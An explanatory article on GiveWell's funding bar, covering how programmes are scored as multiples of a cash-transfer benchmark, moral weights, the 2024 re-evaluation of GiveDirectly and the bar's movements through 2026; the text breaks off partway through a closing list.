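# GiveWell's funding bar and its multiples of cash transfers

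## What the bar measures and how a multiple is calculated

GiveWell is an American charity evaluator and grantmaker. It looks for programmes, mostly in global health, that save or improve as many lives as possible for the money, and directs donations to them. It expects its grants to total more than $1 billion in 2026, up from $418 million in 2025 (GiveWell, *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs*). For nearly every programme, GiveWell estimates the good done per dollar and states the result as a multiple of a fixed reference value, the benchmark, which represents giving cash to very poor people. The funding bar is the lowest multiple at which GiveWell will generally fund a programme. As of May 2026 the bar is 6, meaning a programme has to do about six times as much good per dollar as the benchmark (GiveWell 2026).

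### Why cash is the yardstick

An unconditional cash transfer gives a poor household money with no rules on how to spend it. GiveDirectly is the best-known charity that does this. It is paying as many as 230,000 adults in Malawi roughly $700 each, about a year of the country's economic output per person (Knight, 2026, *The World's Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy*).

Cash is a useful benchmark for other programmes because a charity could give households the money instead. Suppose a charity spends $50 per household on goats, training or water filters. If the families would have bought something more useful to them with the $50, the charity has done less good than it could have, and its donors should replace the programme with cash. The benchmark is demanding because cash works. *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis* (Knight, 2026)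 reprints the abstract of a meta-analysis of 115 studies of 72 cash programmes in low- and middle-income countries. The average effects were strong and positive on ten of thirteen outcomes, including food consumption, income, school enrolment and children's height for their age. Labour supply also rose, which is evidence against the worry that free money makes people idle.

A programme can still beat cash if it delivers something that a family cannot easily buy. One example is seasonal malaria chemoprevention, a monthly course of preventive medicine for young children. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) puts the cost at $5 to $6 per child per year, but a mother with $6 probably could not buy the treatment. GiveWell believes that the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends that governments prohibit private sale of the drugs where campaigns operate.

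The argument from choice is limited, though, because small children receive most of the benefit of a malaria campaign and would not be the ones spending the cash. The claim that such a campaign beats cash therefore depends on somebody's judgement of what a child's life is worth relative to a household's income.

### Units of value and moral weights

GiveWell makes that judgement explicit. Its unit of value is the good done by doubling one very poor person's consumption for one year, where consumption means the goods and services that the person uses. Every other outcome gets a moral weight, which is its worth in those units. GiveWell (2025) sets out the current weights, last updated in July 2025:

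| Outcome | Units of value |
|---|---|
| Doubling one person's consumption for a year | 1 |
| Averting a year of healthy life lost to disability | 2.3 |
| Averting the death of a newborn | 84 |
| Averting the death of a child aged one to four | 127 |
| Averting the death of a child aged five to nine | 134 |
| Averting the death of a forty-year-old | 86 |
| Averting the death of someone over 80 | 12 |

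So preventing a two-year-old's death counts for as much as doubling the consumption of 127 people for a year.

In early 2019 GiveWell still set these values by combining the personal views of its staff, which gave 48 units for averting a child's death and 85 for an adult's. That year it paid IDinsight, a research organisation, to survey about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. The respondents cared more about averting deaths, relative to income, than GiveWell's staff did, and they valued young children's lives well above adults'. GiveWell then set both figures at 100. In 2020 it asked about 70 of its largest donors to compare deaths at different ages, and it used their answers to adjust the flat 100 by age, which produced the values in the table.

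IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that a substantial share of respondents chose to save one more life however many cash transfers the interviewers set against it. This weakens the survey evidence, because those answers don't provide the exchange rate between lives and income that GiveWell needed. GiveWell calls its approach unsatisfactory and attributes it to "a number of ad hoc projects and practical adjustments". It commissioned new studies from IDinsight in 2025.

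### The benchmark, step by step

The benchmark is the number of these units that a dollar of cash buys. GiveWell starts from a person who consumes $2.15 a day, which was the World Bank's poverty line when GiveWell set the benchmark. That figure is in 2017 dollars at purchasing-power parity (PPP), which adjusts for local prices, so $1 at PPP buys in Malawi what $1 bought in the United States in 2017.

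A person living on $2.15 a day consumes about $785 a year at PPP. Doubling that consumption for a year takes another $785 at PPP and produces one unit of value. This costs much less in ordinary dollars because food and other basics are cheaper in poor countries. GiveWell calculates approximately 0.003 units of value per dollar, or one unit for about $333. These figures imply that an ordinary dollar buys about 2.4 times as much as a PPP dollar, though the ratio is imprecise because 0.003 is rounded.

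In the benchmark, GiveWell counts only the extra consumption from the cash. It leaves out any effect on deaths or health, and any benefit to the local economy when recipients spend the money. A real cash programme can therefore score above 1x, and GiveWell now rates GiveDirectly's at three to four times the benchmark.

The last column below shows the most a programme could spend to avert the death of a child aged one to four and still reach each multiple, if it had no other benefits.

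| Multiple of the benchmark | Cost of one unit of value | Cost per death averted, ages one to four |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | $333 | $42,300 |
| 6x | $56 | $7,100 |
| 8x | $42 | $5,300 |
| 10x | $33 | $4,200 |

Not all of GiveWell's public figures match this benchmark. At the benchmark, $10,000 buys about 30 units, but GiveWell's July 2025 blog post *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* estimates that a $10,000 donation doubles the consumption of around 15 people for a year. The post describes its figures as very rough, and the twofold difference is a fair indication of how rough they are.

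### Working one programme through

The malaria medicine illustrates the whole calculation. The figures below are for Burkina Faso and come from GiveWell's December 2023 model, when GiveWell still labelled its multiples "x cash". The value of the benchmark has hardly changed since, so these multiples are comparable with today's.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| $1,000,000 ÷ $5.69 per child | 176,000 children |
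| × 0.67% yearly risk of death × 70% of it in the malaria season × 79% reduction | about 650 deaths averted |
| $1,000,000 ÷ 650 | about $1,500 per death |
| 650 × 116 units per death | about 76,000 units, or 0.076 per dollar |
| ÷ benchmark | 23x |
| Adding later income and deaths averted at older ages | about 29x |
| After adjustments of +19%, −8%, −0.3% and −43% | 18x |

Several of these inputs combine measurement with judgement. To estimate the risk of death, GiveWell takes published estimates of malaria deaths and adds 0.75 deaths from other causes for each malaria death, because evidence indicates that malaria control tends to prevent more deaths than those attributed to malaria. The 79% is based on a meta-analysis in which the medicine cut malaria cases by 75%. GiveWell adjusts that figure slightly and assumes that deaths fall by the same proportion as cases.

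The income effect makes up 16% of the modelled benefits. GiveWell estimates it from two studies of historical campaigns to eradicate malaria. People who were children during those campaigns earned more as adults. GiveWell discounts the combined estimate by 70% because it has doubts about the quality of the evidence.

The largest adjustment by far, −43%, is for what GiveWell calls "funging". If another funder would have paid for the campaign anyway, GiveWell's money in effect goes to whatever that funder does instead. GiveWell puts the chance of this at 10% to 65%, depending on the location, and calls its guesses speculative. In Burkina Faso, varying this adjustment alone from GiveWell's 25th to 75th percentile changes the final multiple from 11x to 24x.

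Dividing 0.076 by the rounded benchmark of 0.003 gives 25x, not GiveWell's published 23x. The published figure implies an unrounded benchmark nearer 0.0033, which would make one unit cost about $300 rather than $333. The weight of 116 is an average over the ages at which children die of malaria, including infancy. If every death fell between ages one and four, the July 2025 weight of 127 would apply, and the final figure would be about 19x.

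The choice of moral weights can change the result much more than that. Suppose someone values doubling a poor person's consumption twice as much as GiveWell does, relative to saving a life. The benchmark's value comes entirely from consumption, so it doubles. The value of the malaria programme's income benefits also doubles, but the value of the deaths it averts stays the same, so the programme's multiple falls from 18x to about 10x.

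### Why cost per life saved is a different number

Many donors know GiveWell for figures like "$5,000 to save a life", but no single rate converts such a figure into a multiple. GiveWell's *Board Review Questions* (2021) equates $5,000 per life with "roughly 8x to 16x". According to a footnote, the conversion depends on the ages at which deaths are averted and on the programme's other benefits.

The maximum cost per death averted depends heavily on age. At 6x a unit costs $56, so a programme that only averted deaths would clear the bar at up to about $7,100 per death averted among children aged one to four, and up to about $4,700 among newborns.

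Grants with nearly the same cost per death averted can have different multiples because of their other benefits. GiveWell's *Helen Keller Intl — Vitamin A Supplementation (December 2024)* puts the cost in Guinea at about $4,100 per death averted among children under five, and its ranges imply an overall multiple between 10x and 12x. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* covers GiveWell's largest grant, $276 million for insecticide-treated nets (ITNs) in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects this grant to avert 67,000 deaths, also at about $4,100 each, but rates it at 16x. Even at 127 units per death, averting these deaths accounts for only about 10x. The rest presumably comes from benefits such as higher income in later life.

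### The bar, a single grant and the average

The bar is a minimum, and most grants are well above it. In its 2025 grantmaking year, GiveWell generally considered programmes at 8x or more, and the average across the money it granted was about 16x.

Arjmand, writing for GiveWell when the bar was 10x, explained that giving $100 to a 12x programme does as much good as giving $1,200 in cash transfers. A reader then asked why so many grants scored far above 10x, since in theory a funder should keep adding money to a programme until its returns fall to the bar. GiveWell replied that it mostly makes yes-or-no decisions, rather than sizing each grant so that the last dollar's returns exactly meet the bar. For example, it might assess mosquito net campaigns in six states and fund the four that are above the bar, and the average for those four would be well above 10x.

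The average is therefore the wrong figure for someone thinking of giving more. Additional money allows GiveWell to fund programmes that would otherwise have missed out, and those tend to be near the bar. In 2025, their multiples would have been closer to 8x than 16x. Estimates can also vary within a single grant. According to GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, the estimates for some provinces are closer to the bar than the grant's overall 16x.

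### How rough the numbers are

GiveWell describes its cost-effectiveness figures as "extremely rough" and says that nobody should take them literally. Its process is meant to establish whether a programme is above the bar, much more than to rank the programmes that are. For the Congo nets grant, the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile is 5.4x to 20.8x, so even the middle half of the plausible outcomes includes values below a bar of 6x. GiveWell's estimates can also differ widely from the trial results behind them. GiveWell (2026) notes that vitamin A supplementation reduced children's risk of death by 19% on average in the trials, but it assumes a reduction of only 1% to 11% in the places it models today. Even with that lower assumption, it rates its most recent vitamin A grant at 25x.

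GiveWell therefore does not base its decisions on the multiple alone. When two programmes have similar estimates, it relies on factors such as an organisation's track record. Arjmand also lists delivery risks that the model may have missed, and whether the final figure matches what the researchers believe. GiveWell can also consider what it would learn from a grant. A small share of grants have no substantial model.

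These considerations can lead GiveWell to fund a programme whose estimate is below the bar. According to GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium — SMC Renewal in South Sudan (October 2024)*, it renewed funding for the malaria medicine there in October 2024 at an estimated 7x, when its bar for such programmes was 8x. One point in the campaign's favour was that it could use medicine already in stock.

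## Why ten times the benchmark is not ten times GiveDirectly

In GiveWell's old label, "x cash", "cash" meant GiveDirectly's flagship programme, Cash for Poverty Relief, which pays about $1,000 once to households in poor parts of Kenya, Malawi, Mozambique, Rwanda and Uganda. GiveWell defined 1x as its own estimate of that programme's impact, 0.003355 units of value per dollar. It had last formally reviewed the evidence in 2019. In its model, GiveWell assumed that recipients in all five countries were about as poor as those in Kenya, and that neighbours who got nothing ended up slightly worse off.

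In November 2024 GiveWell raised its estimate of how much good GiveDirectly's cash transfer programme does per dollar. *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* puts the new estimate at three to four times the old one, with an average of 3.3 times across countries. The estimate rose because GiveWell changed its interpretation of the evidence, while GiveDirectly was still running the same kind of programme.

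### What went into the rise

The table splits GiveWell's cumulative figures into steps. The last column gives each step's share of the rise in Rwanda, GiveWell's median country.

| Change to the model | Kenya | Malawi | Rwanda | Share of rise, Rwanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old estimate | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | |
| Gains to nearby households | +0.8 | +1.0 | +0.9 | 39% |
| Fewer deaths | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.3 | 13% |
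| Recipients poorer than assumed | +0.1 | +0.7 | +0.4 | 17% |
| Recipients' gains last longer | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.4 | 17% |
| Smaller benefits and deductions | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 13% |
| New estimate | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.3 | |

The shares are approximate, because the steps interact: poorer recipients also make the gains to their neighbours count for more.

Recipients' own consumption still provides about half of the programme's total value. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024) calculates this value for each country. In Kenya, $1 million reaches about 4,079 people with the equivalent of $488 each at PPP. GiveWell assumes that they spend 57% of it in the first year, which adds $278 to a starting consumption of $652. Doubling consumption is worth one unit, so a smaller gain is worth the base-two logarithm of the ratio of new to old consumption: log₂(1 + 278/652) = 0.51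 units per person. The gain is 13% in the second year and then shrinks by about a fifth a year until year ten. The old model had a gain of only about 5% for most of those years. GiveWell also deducts 10% because richer recipients seem to gain more.

This comes to 4,196 units per $1 million in Kenya and 6,746 in Malawi, where recipients live on $1.29 a day, compared with $1.79 in Kenya. These values are 1.25 and 2.0 times the old benchmark, so the programme exceeds it even without counting effects on neighbours' incomes or child deaths.

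### The Kenyan experiment

The largest step in the table rests mainly on one experiment. Between 2014 and 2017 GiveDirectly paid $1,000 each to more than 10,500 households in Siaya county, western Kenya. Economists including Dennis Egger, Edward Miguel and a co-founder of GiveDirectly studied the effects on the whole local economy. They randomly chose which of 653 villages to treat, and in the treated villages every household with a thatched roof, about a third of the total, got the money. They also randomised clusters of about ten villages, treating two-thirds of the villages in some clusters and one-third in others, so they could compare households near a lot of new money with households near little.

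About 18 months later, recipients consumed 13% more than similar households in distant control villages. Nearby households that received nothing also consumed 13% more, and there were about four of them for every recipient household. Prices rose by only 0.1%. Egger and colleagues estimated in 2022 that each dollar generated $2.50 of local economic activity. They attribute this to idle capacity. For example, a miller whose machine stands unused half the day can grind more grain without charging more for it.

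GiveWell converts the 2.5 into a gain for non-recipients by multiplying it down. The Kenyan figures are:

2.5 × 70% × 60% × 80% × 80% ≈ 67% of recipients' own gain

The 70% removes the recipients' share, which the model already counts. The 60% reflects doubts about the result itself, and the first 80% reflects doubts that it would hold elsewhere. The final 80% allows for richer households capturing more of the benefit. Good evidence supports that last concern. Among non-recipients, those too well off to qualify consumed $411 more a year, while those who would have qualified consumed a statistically insignificant $21 more.

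It is also reasonable to doubt the result. The estimate of 2.5 has a standard error of 1.7, so it is compatible with no spillover. Four other papers on GiveDirectly's programme found no spillovers or mildly negative ones. In one of them, non-recipients in treated villages consumed 16% less after three years than households in control villages. But GiveWell thinks the Siaya experiment has the better design, and an outside economist it paid to reanalyse the data found no major problems.

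It is harder to judge whether the result applies elsewhere. GiveDirectly now usually pays every household in a village, often in places poorer and more remote than Siaya, where extra money may raise prices instead of output. This happened in the Philippines, where a government cash programme raised the prices of perishable foods such as eggs by 6–8% in the most remote and heavily covered villages, and child stunting there rose by 11 percentage points. GiveWell therefore uses a lower figure for Malawi, 59% of recipients' gain.

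These discounts are all guesses, and the experts GiveWell consulted disagreed about them. Egger thought them somewhat conservative, while Berk Özler, another economist who studies cash transfers, thought some slightly generous. Without any discount for doubt, GiveWell's estimate for the whole programme would be 4x to 6x. Rwanda's estimate falls from 3.3x to 2.3x if spillovers are at the 25th percentile of GiveWell's range. The size of the revision therefore depends heavily on spillovers, but the programme would remain well above 1x even if they were close to zero.

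### Fewer deaths, but at a high price

*Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) followed up the same villages in 2023 and recorded more than 100,000 births. In recipient households where a woman was pregnant while the payments were arriving, 48% fewer infants died before their first birthday and 45% fewer children died before their fifth. Hospital deliveries rose by 45%. Women in late pregnancy or the first three months after birth worked 24 fewer hours a week, a fall of about half. The effect faded quickly when the money came more than three months from the birth.

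GiveWell halves the 45% effect to 23%. The full effect would imply that children in these poor households died at a rate a third below the Kenyan average, which GiveWell finds hard to believe. GiveWell also objected that it had seen no analysis of how the cash saved lives. Walker and colleagues now offer one, and the evidence on rest and hospital care makes the effect more plausible than it looked in 2024.

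The discount makes little difference to the final multiple, however. Even if GiveWell accepted the 45% in full, its estimate for Kenya would rise only from 2.6x to 2.9x, because $1 million there reaches about 525 children under five, of whom about 27 would otherwise die. Preventing 23% of those deaths saves six children, at more than $160,000 each, compared with about $1,500 per death prevented by the malaria campaign in Burkina Faso.

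The remaining adjustments add a net 8%. GiveWell deducts 2% for fraud and waste, 5% in case earmarked donations free GiveDirectly to spend other money on weaker programmes, and 2% for resentment among people left out. It adds 17% for better health, children's development and money attracted from other funders.

### Why the grants and the bar did not move

The new estimate brought GiveDirectly closer to GiveWell's funding bar but still left it below. In late 2024 GiveWell estimated that GiveDirectly's flagship program was 30–40% as cost-effective as GiveWell's marginal funding opportunity, so GiveWell had no reason to redirect grants.

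The bar stayed at 10x because GiveWell kept its benchmark fixed. A bar of 10x meant about 0.034 units of value per dollar both before and after the re-evaluation. If GiveWell had redefined 1x as its new estimate of GiveDirectly, every other multiple would have shrunk by a factor of 3.3. The bar would have fallen from 10x to 3x and the malaria campaign in Burkina Faso from 18x to about 5.5x, so the same programmes would have passed.

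GiveWell asked readers to think of the benchmark as its "pre-2024 estimate of the impacts of cash transfers in Kenya". This preserved comparisons with past grants but made the label "cash" misleading, because for a year GiveWell estimated that GiveDirectly's transfers were worth three to four times the benchmark.

In November 2025 GiveWell dropped the label and based the benchmark on the poverty line instead. Its main stated reasons were to distinguish the benchmark from GiveDirectly's programme and to have a reference point that would not need updating whenever that programme or the evidence on it changed. GiveWell chose this definition partly because the result, about 0.003 units per dollar, was close to the old value. A reader commenting on the 2024 announcement had suggested something similar, a constant "cash value" that left out spillovers.

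The table below converts the bar into multiples of GiveDirectly. It is simple division of GiveWell's figures.

| Bar, as a multiple of the benchmark | If GiveDirectly is at 4x | If GiveDirectly is at 3x |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 times GiveDirectly | 3.3 times GiveDirectly |
| 8 | 2 times | 2.7 times |
| 6 | 1.5 times | 2 times |

On GiveWell's current estimates, a programme described as "10x cash" in an old grant page does about three times as much good as a donation to GiveDirectly, not the ten times a reader could easily infer. GiveWell has since lowered its bar from "10x cash" to "6x our benchmark". The two scales are almost the same, so this was a real reduction rather than a conversion from one scale to the other.

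The ratios are also less certain than they appear in the table. GiveWell's 25th to 75th percentile range for Rwanda is 2.0x to 4.1x, so a bar of 6x could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 3 times GiveDirectly.

### Is the comparison fair?

GiveDirectly welcomed the new estimate but disputed the discounts, which cut the Kenyan spillovers by more than half. It cited newer modelling by the same team, which predicts multipliers that are larger in remote places and fall little as transfers grow. GiveWell had considered this work and was only partly persuaded, because the prediction about larger transfers assumes that workers can move easily from farming into other trades. If they cannot, the model predicts 24% inflation and a multiplier of just 1.1 for a transfer worth 60% of the local economy.

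GiveDirectly also objected to the assumption that recipients' gains fade. In unpublished results from Siaya, recipients were still consuming 12% more than the control group after five to seven years, about three times what GiveWell assumes for that point. GiveWell gave these results little weight before peer review. Long follow-ups of one-off grants in Uganda and Ethiopia had found that recipients' advantage largely disappeared. Taken at face value, the Siaya results would raise the estimate for Malawi from 3.8x to 5.5x, just short of today's bar. GiveDirectly expected the researchers to release the Siaya results in 2026.

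A broader complaint is that counting only consumption and health leaves out other benefits of cash that people value, such as peace of mind. GiveWell replies that people probably had these benefits in mind when they told its surveyors how much cash was worth to them, so adding the benefits separately would count them twice. This is plausible, but GiveWell has no direct evidence of what respondents were thinking.

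If GiveDirectly gets credit for gains to its recipients' neighbours, health programmes might deserve the same credit, since people who avoided malaria as children may spend their extra earnings locally. When a reader raised this, GiveWell replied that it expected much smaller spillovers from health programmes, because GiveDirectly's money reaches whole villages almost at once, while the extra earnings from malaria prevention are smaller and more dispersed. GiveWell called this an intuition and said it hoped to test it in 2025.

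The possible correction looks modest for malaria medicine, because later income is only 16% of the modelled benefits in Burkina Faso. Adding spillovers to that income at the 60–70% rate GiveWell uses for GiveDirectly would raise the total by about a tenth, from 18x to roughly 20x. The correction would matter more for programmes that work mainly by raising incomes.

### Evidence and new variants since 2024

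GiveWell updated its report in October 2025 to cite the published mortality results and kept its overall estimate at 3x to 4x. The most informative new evidence on spillovers should come from Malawi. In January 2025 GiveWell granted $491,700 towards a trial led by Egger, in which GiveDirectly pays $550 to each of 110,000 adults in the district of Chiradzulu. Relative to the local economy, the transfers are about ten times as large as in Siaya, and everyone in a treated village qualifies. GiveWell's *University of Oxford — Support for GiveDirectly General Equilibrium RCT in Malawi* (2025) gives a 20% chance that the multiplier will exceed 2.5, and a 33% chance that GiveWell's average estimate for GiveDirectly will exceed 4x by May 2029. GiveWell worried that the researchers might favour GiveDirectly, so it required them to publish their data and code and to keep GiveDirectly's employees off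 the team. TIME (2026) reported in April that the trial was under way.

GiveWell is also paying GiveDirectly to look for a version that clears the bar. An $89,347 scoping grant in March 2025 led to about $4.6 million for three pilots that November. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly — Pilots of Cash Transfer Program Variations, November 2025* (2026) sets out both organisations' estimates:

| Pilot | GiveWell's estimate | GiveDirectly's estimate |
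|---|---|---|
| Malawi: grants to local businesses before households get cash | 6x | 8x |
| Mozambique: cash mainly for adults aged 18 to 35 in a very poor district | 5x | 8x |
| Uganda: cash timed to the opening of a new footbridge | 4x | 6x |

The Malawi pilot addresses the inflation problem directly, since businesses that have already expanded can meet new demand without raising prices. It is also the only one of the three that is part of a randomised trial. The Mozambique pilot has no control group, and the Uganda pilot relies on a comparison with older data on bridges. GiveWell justified the grant mainly by the chance of finding something it could fund on a large scale. It put the odds that it would fund each version further at 57% for Malawi, 36% for Mozambique and 20% for Uganda.

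GiveDirectly is testing another variant in Kenya, cash for pregnant women, which follows from the mortality findings. If cash saves infants only when it arrives near the birth, paying every household in a village is an expensive way to reach them. GiveDirectly's *Early insights from 1,500 Kenyan mothers* (2026) reports that the charity has paid nearly 1,500 pregnant women since September 2025, and that spending on healthcare is six times what it sees in its general programme. These early figures don't measure deaths. Walker and colleagues calculate that cash for women in the third trimester could match several WHO-recommended maternal and child health measures on cost per child's death averted, before counting any gain in consumption.

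## How GiveWell sets the bar and what its movements show

In effect, GiveWell lists the programmes it has found from best to worst and puts the bar where the money runs out. Let S(m) be the amount that programmes at multiple m or better can absorb in a year, and F the funds GiveWell expects to have. The bar b is then the multiple at which

S(b) ≈ F

GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) explains that GiveWell keeps the bar at a level where it expects to fund everything it finds above it. If F grows, GiveWell can fund programmes further down the list, so the bar falls. If S grows, better programmes use up the money sooner, so the bar rises. With a fixed budget, a higher bar therefore means that good opportunities have become more plentiful, not scarcer.

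The July 2022 figures illustrate the rule. GiveWell (2022) expected to raise $500–600 million that year and to find up to $750 million of programmes at 6x or better. Berger and Favaloro (2022) estimated in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022* that at least $600 million of programmes would reach 8x. They were writing for Open Philanthropy, GiveWell's largest donor, now called Coefficient Giving. On those numbers the money would run out at 8x or a little above, but GiveWell set the bar at 10x.

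### Slack in the rule

A reader asked why the bar was 10x. Miranda Kaplan, replying for GiveWell, agreed that the choice of level had been "somewhat arbitrary", but she thought there were two reasons for a higher, firmer bar, with any surplus carried into the next year. GiveWell makes grants throughout the year, so if it funds 7x programmes in the spring, it may have nothing left for a 12x programme in the autumn. It also cannot forecast its income well, because donations move with the stock market.

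Because GiveWell carries money over, its bar in one year depends on what it expects in later years. In the ideal version Berger and Favaloro describe, a funder would rank every grant it could make over the next 50 years, fund them from the top until its assets ran out, and use the last grant's multiple as the bar throughout. Nobody can draw up such a list, but their rough model suggested spending 8–10% of the remaining assets each year.

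GiveWell used to aim for a balance of zero at the end of each year, but it now plans to start each year with enough money for all of that year's grants, before counting new donations. The change covers its All Grants Fund and unrestricted donations, while money for its top charities still goes out within about a quarter. Under this policy, the bar in a given year should depend heavily on how much donors gave the year before.

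Research capacity is the other source of slack, because GiveWell can only fund programmes that someone has investigated. GiveWell raised $616 million in 2025 and directed $427 million (GiveWell 2026). The new reserve policy may explain much of that gap, but Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) also predicted that operational constraints would stop GiveWell from spending all of Coefficient's money in 2026. S(m) is therefore only the supply that GiveWell has found and vetted, which is smaller than the total supply.

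### The record

| Date | Bar | Funds and opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2021 | about 8x | GiveWell aimed to match grants to funds raised |
| 2021 | 5x to 8x | More money than programmes above the bar |
| Early 2022 | about 6x | GiveWell expected another surplus |
| July 2022 | 10x | Income forecast down, opportunities up |
| November 2025 | 8x | No stated reason; donations were growing quickly |
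| By May 2026 | 6x | Funding projections up |

The 2021 surplus caused a public argument. GiveWell expected to raise at least $500 million that year and had already relaxed its bar, but it still could not find enough programmes. GiveWell's *We aim to cost-effectively direct around $1 billion annually by 2025* (2021) announced that it would carry about $110 million into 2022, because the programmes it could fund immediately were much less cost-effective. *GiveWell's move to delay $110M reopens debate on giving now vs. later* (Beasley, 2021) reports that GiveWell considered giving the money to GiveDirectly, then advised Open Philanthropy to hold on to it. Joe Huston, GiveDirectly's managing director, accused GiveWell of "thinking too small", underestimating the harm of waiting and ignoring the views of people in poverty. He also worried about the message this sent to donors, many of whom rely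 on GiveWell to tell them what opportunities are available.

By GiveWell's own estimates, waiting did more good than spending the money immediately. A dollar spent at the margin in 2021 would have bought 5x to 8x, while a dollar carried into the second half of 2022 could buy at least 10x. This was partly luck, because GiveWell had expected a similar surplus in 2022 and did not foresee the fall in the markets. GiveWell later re-estimated GiveDirectly at 3x to 4x, which makes Huston's case look stronger than it did at the time but is still below what GiveWell was declining to fund.

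Huston's concern about the signal also has some support. Berger wrote that he felt partly responsible for GiveWell's 2022 funding gap. He thought some donors had held off because Open Philanthropy had talked publicly about giving $500 million that year and GiveWell had disclosed its surplus. GiveWell actually carried over well under $110 million, because it had miscalculated its expected income and spending.

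In 2022, GiveWell announced that it had raised its bar to 10x, "up from 6x". Some accounts mistakenly give the earlier figure as 8x, which was the bar before 2021. The practical change was probably smaller than the move from 6x to 10x suggests, because most of the grants that GiveWell found in 2021 were at 8x or better despite the looser bar. Berger also guessed that GiveWell's marginal grant in 2022 would be only about 20% more cost-effective than the year before.

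The cut to 8x is harder to explain, because GiveWell (2025) gave no reason when it mentioned the cut in December 2025, a month after making it. The change of benchmark that month can't be the cause, because it left the value almost the same. Coefficient Giving's renewed support is also unlikely to be the cause, since its board approved the $175 million for 2026 only on 8 December. Rising donations are the most likely cause. GiveWell raised 49% more in 2025 than in 2024. The cut may also have made an existing practice official, since GiveWell was already using an 8x bar for seasonal malaria medicine in October 2024.

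GiveWell attributes the next cut, from 8x to 6x, to higher funding projections. In February 2026 it planned to grant $500 million or more that year, and by July it expected to grant close to $1 billion or more. It estimated that the lower bar might lead to about $90 million of grants in 2026 that it would not otherwise have made.

### After Coefficient Giving's 2026 commitments

The bar was already at 6x when the largest commitments came. On 23 July, Coefficient Giving (2026), in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, raised its commitment for the year from $175 million to $1 billion and called the increase "a one-off surge". Four months later, Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grantmaking in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028.

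Coefficient Giving's main reason in July was that it expected Good Ventures, its main funder, and others to give much more to global health in the coming years. It warned that much of this money depends on very volatile assets and might never appear. Reid says the November increase happened mainly because Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind Good Ventures, wanted to spend faster. He thinks this makes sense partly because saving a life costs less now than it will once the expected money arrives and more donors are competing for the same programmes. Spending early also gives charities time to hire and expand.

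The July commitment did not move the bar at first, and GiveWell still gave it as 6x in September. Coefficient, which had just cut its own bar to a level it equates with roughly 4.5x, had said that GiveWell might lower its bar further. Reid expected the November money to reduce the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's marginal grants but gave no new figure for the bar.

### Why grants sit so far above the bar

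GiveWell's yes-or-no decisions about whole campaigns only partly explain why its average exceeds its bar. This would happen even if GiveWell sized every grant perfectly. Suppose the first dollar to a programme returns 24x and the return falls steadily to 8x for the last dollar. GiveWell would have funded that programme right down to an 8x bar, yet the average return would be 16x, the same as GiveWell's average for 2025.

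Another funder's limits can also stop a programme from growing, as with mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Global Fund, an international financing body that has historically paid for most of the country's net campaigns, caps the share of its malaria money that any one country can get. GiveWell estimated that, without its $276 million grant for nets, about 16 of the 26 provinces would have had no mass campaign between 2027 and 2029. GiveWell's previous record was $96.3 million. According to its *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”*, Coefficient Giving supplied $212.2 million of the new grant.

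About $180 million buys enough nets for campaigns in every province. The obvious next use for money is to replace nets sooner, because GiveWell found that about half are no longer in good condition after 18 months, while campaigns run 30 to 40 months apart. It therefore set aside $54 million for second campaigns in five provinces with a lot of malaria, provided the national malaria programme and its partners agree. Even this plan means 31 campaigns, up from 21 in the previous funding cycle, and GiveWell worried about overloading the people who run them. It was also unsure how other funders would react to one donor paying for about two-thirds of a country's nets. These concerns are reasons to stop well before the estimated return falls to 6x.

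The grant also shows how hard it is to measure the return on the next dollar. It pays for 92 million nets, but GiveWell counts only about 46 million as additional. Without the grant, the Global Fund would have spent about $115 million to buy and deliver nets. GiveWell now expects the Global Fund to spend that money on delivery alone.

*GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, a forum post from August 2026, argues that calling a charity "full" makes no sense, because almost any project could absorb more money at some level of cost-effectiveness. It suggests describing the Congo programme as fully funded at a "price" of about 16x. The first point is right, but 16x is the average for the whole grant. An economist would define the price as the return on the last dollar, which is lower because some provinces are closer to the bar.

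### Are good opportunities running out?

GiveWell's bar fell from 10x to 6x in under a year, but the record gives little reason to think it has used up its best programmes. In 2022 the bar rose because income fell and the supply of opportunities grew. GiveWell had found about $500 million of grants in 2021, and in July 2022 it expected to find up to $750 million at 6x or better. Open Philanthropy raised its estimate of programmes at 8x or better from $430 million to at least $600 million. Its assets had fallen by about 40%, and it cut its planned contribution from $500 million to $350 million.

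GiveWell lowered its bar in 2026 because it expected more money, but the lower bar explains only a small part of that year's growth in grants. If GiveWell grants $1 billion in 2026, that will be about $580 million more than in 2025. Only about $90 million of the increase comes from programmes between 6x and 8x. The other $490 million or so went, or will go, to programmes that would have passed the old bar. The Congo nets account for more than half of that $490 million.

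Supply at the same multiple can also be compared between years. In November 2022, GiveWell (2022) had found roughly $600 million of programmes above its 10x bar and another $300 million between 6x and 10x, for a total of $900 million. In 2026 it expected to grant about $1 billion with a 6x bar. US prices rose by roughly a tenth over that period, so the two amounts are nearly equal in real terms. These figures are consistent with a supply curve that stayed where it was while GiveWell finally raised enough money to move along it.

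However, the match could be a coincidence, because several things changed between the two dates:

- Governments cut foreign aid, which left good programmes without money. GiveWell traced about $53 million of its 2025 grants, and about $50 million in the first half of 2026, directly to these cuts. It says that the cuts also affected many of its other programmes, so the full effect could be much larger.
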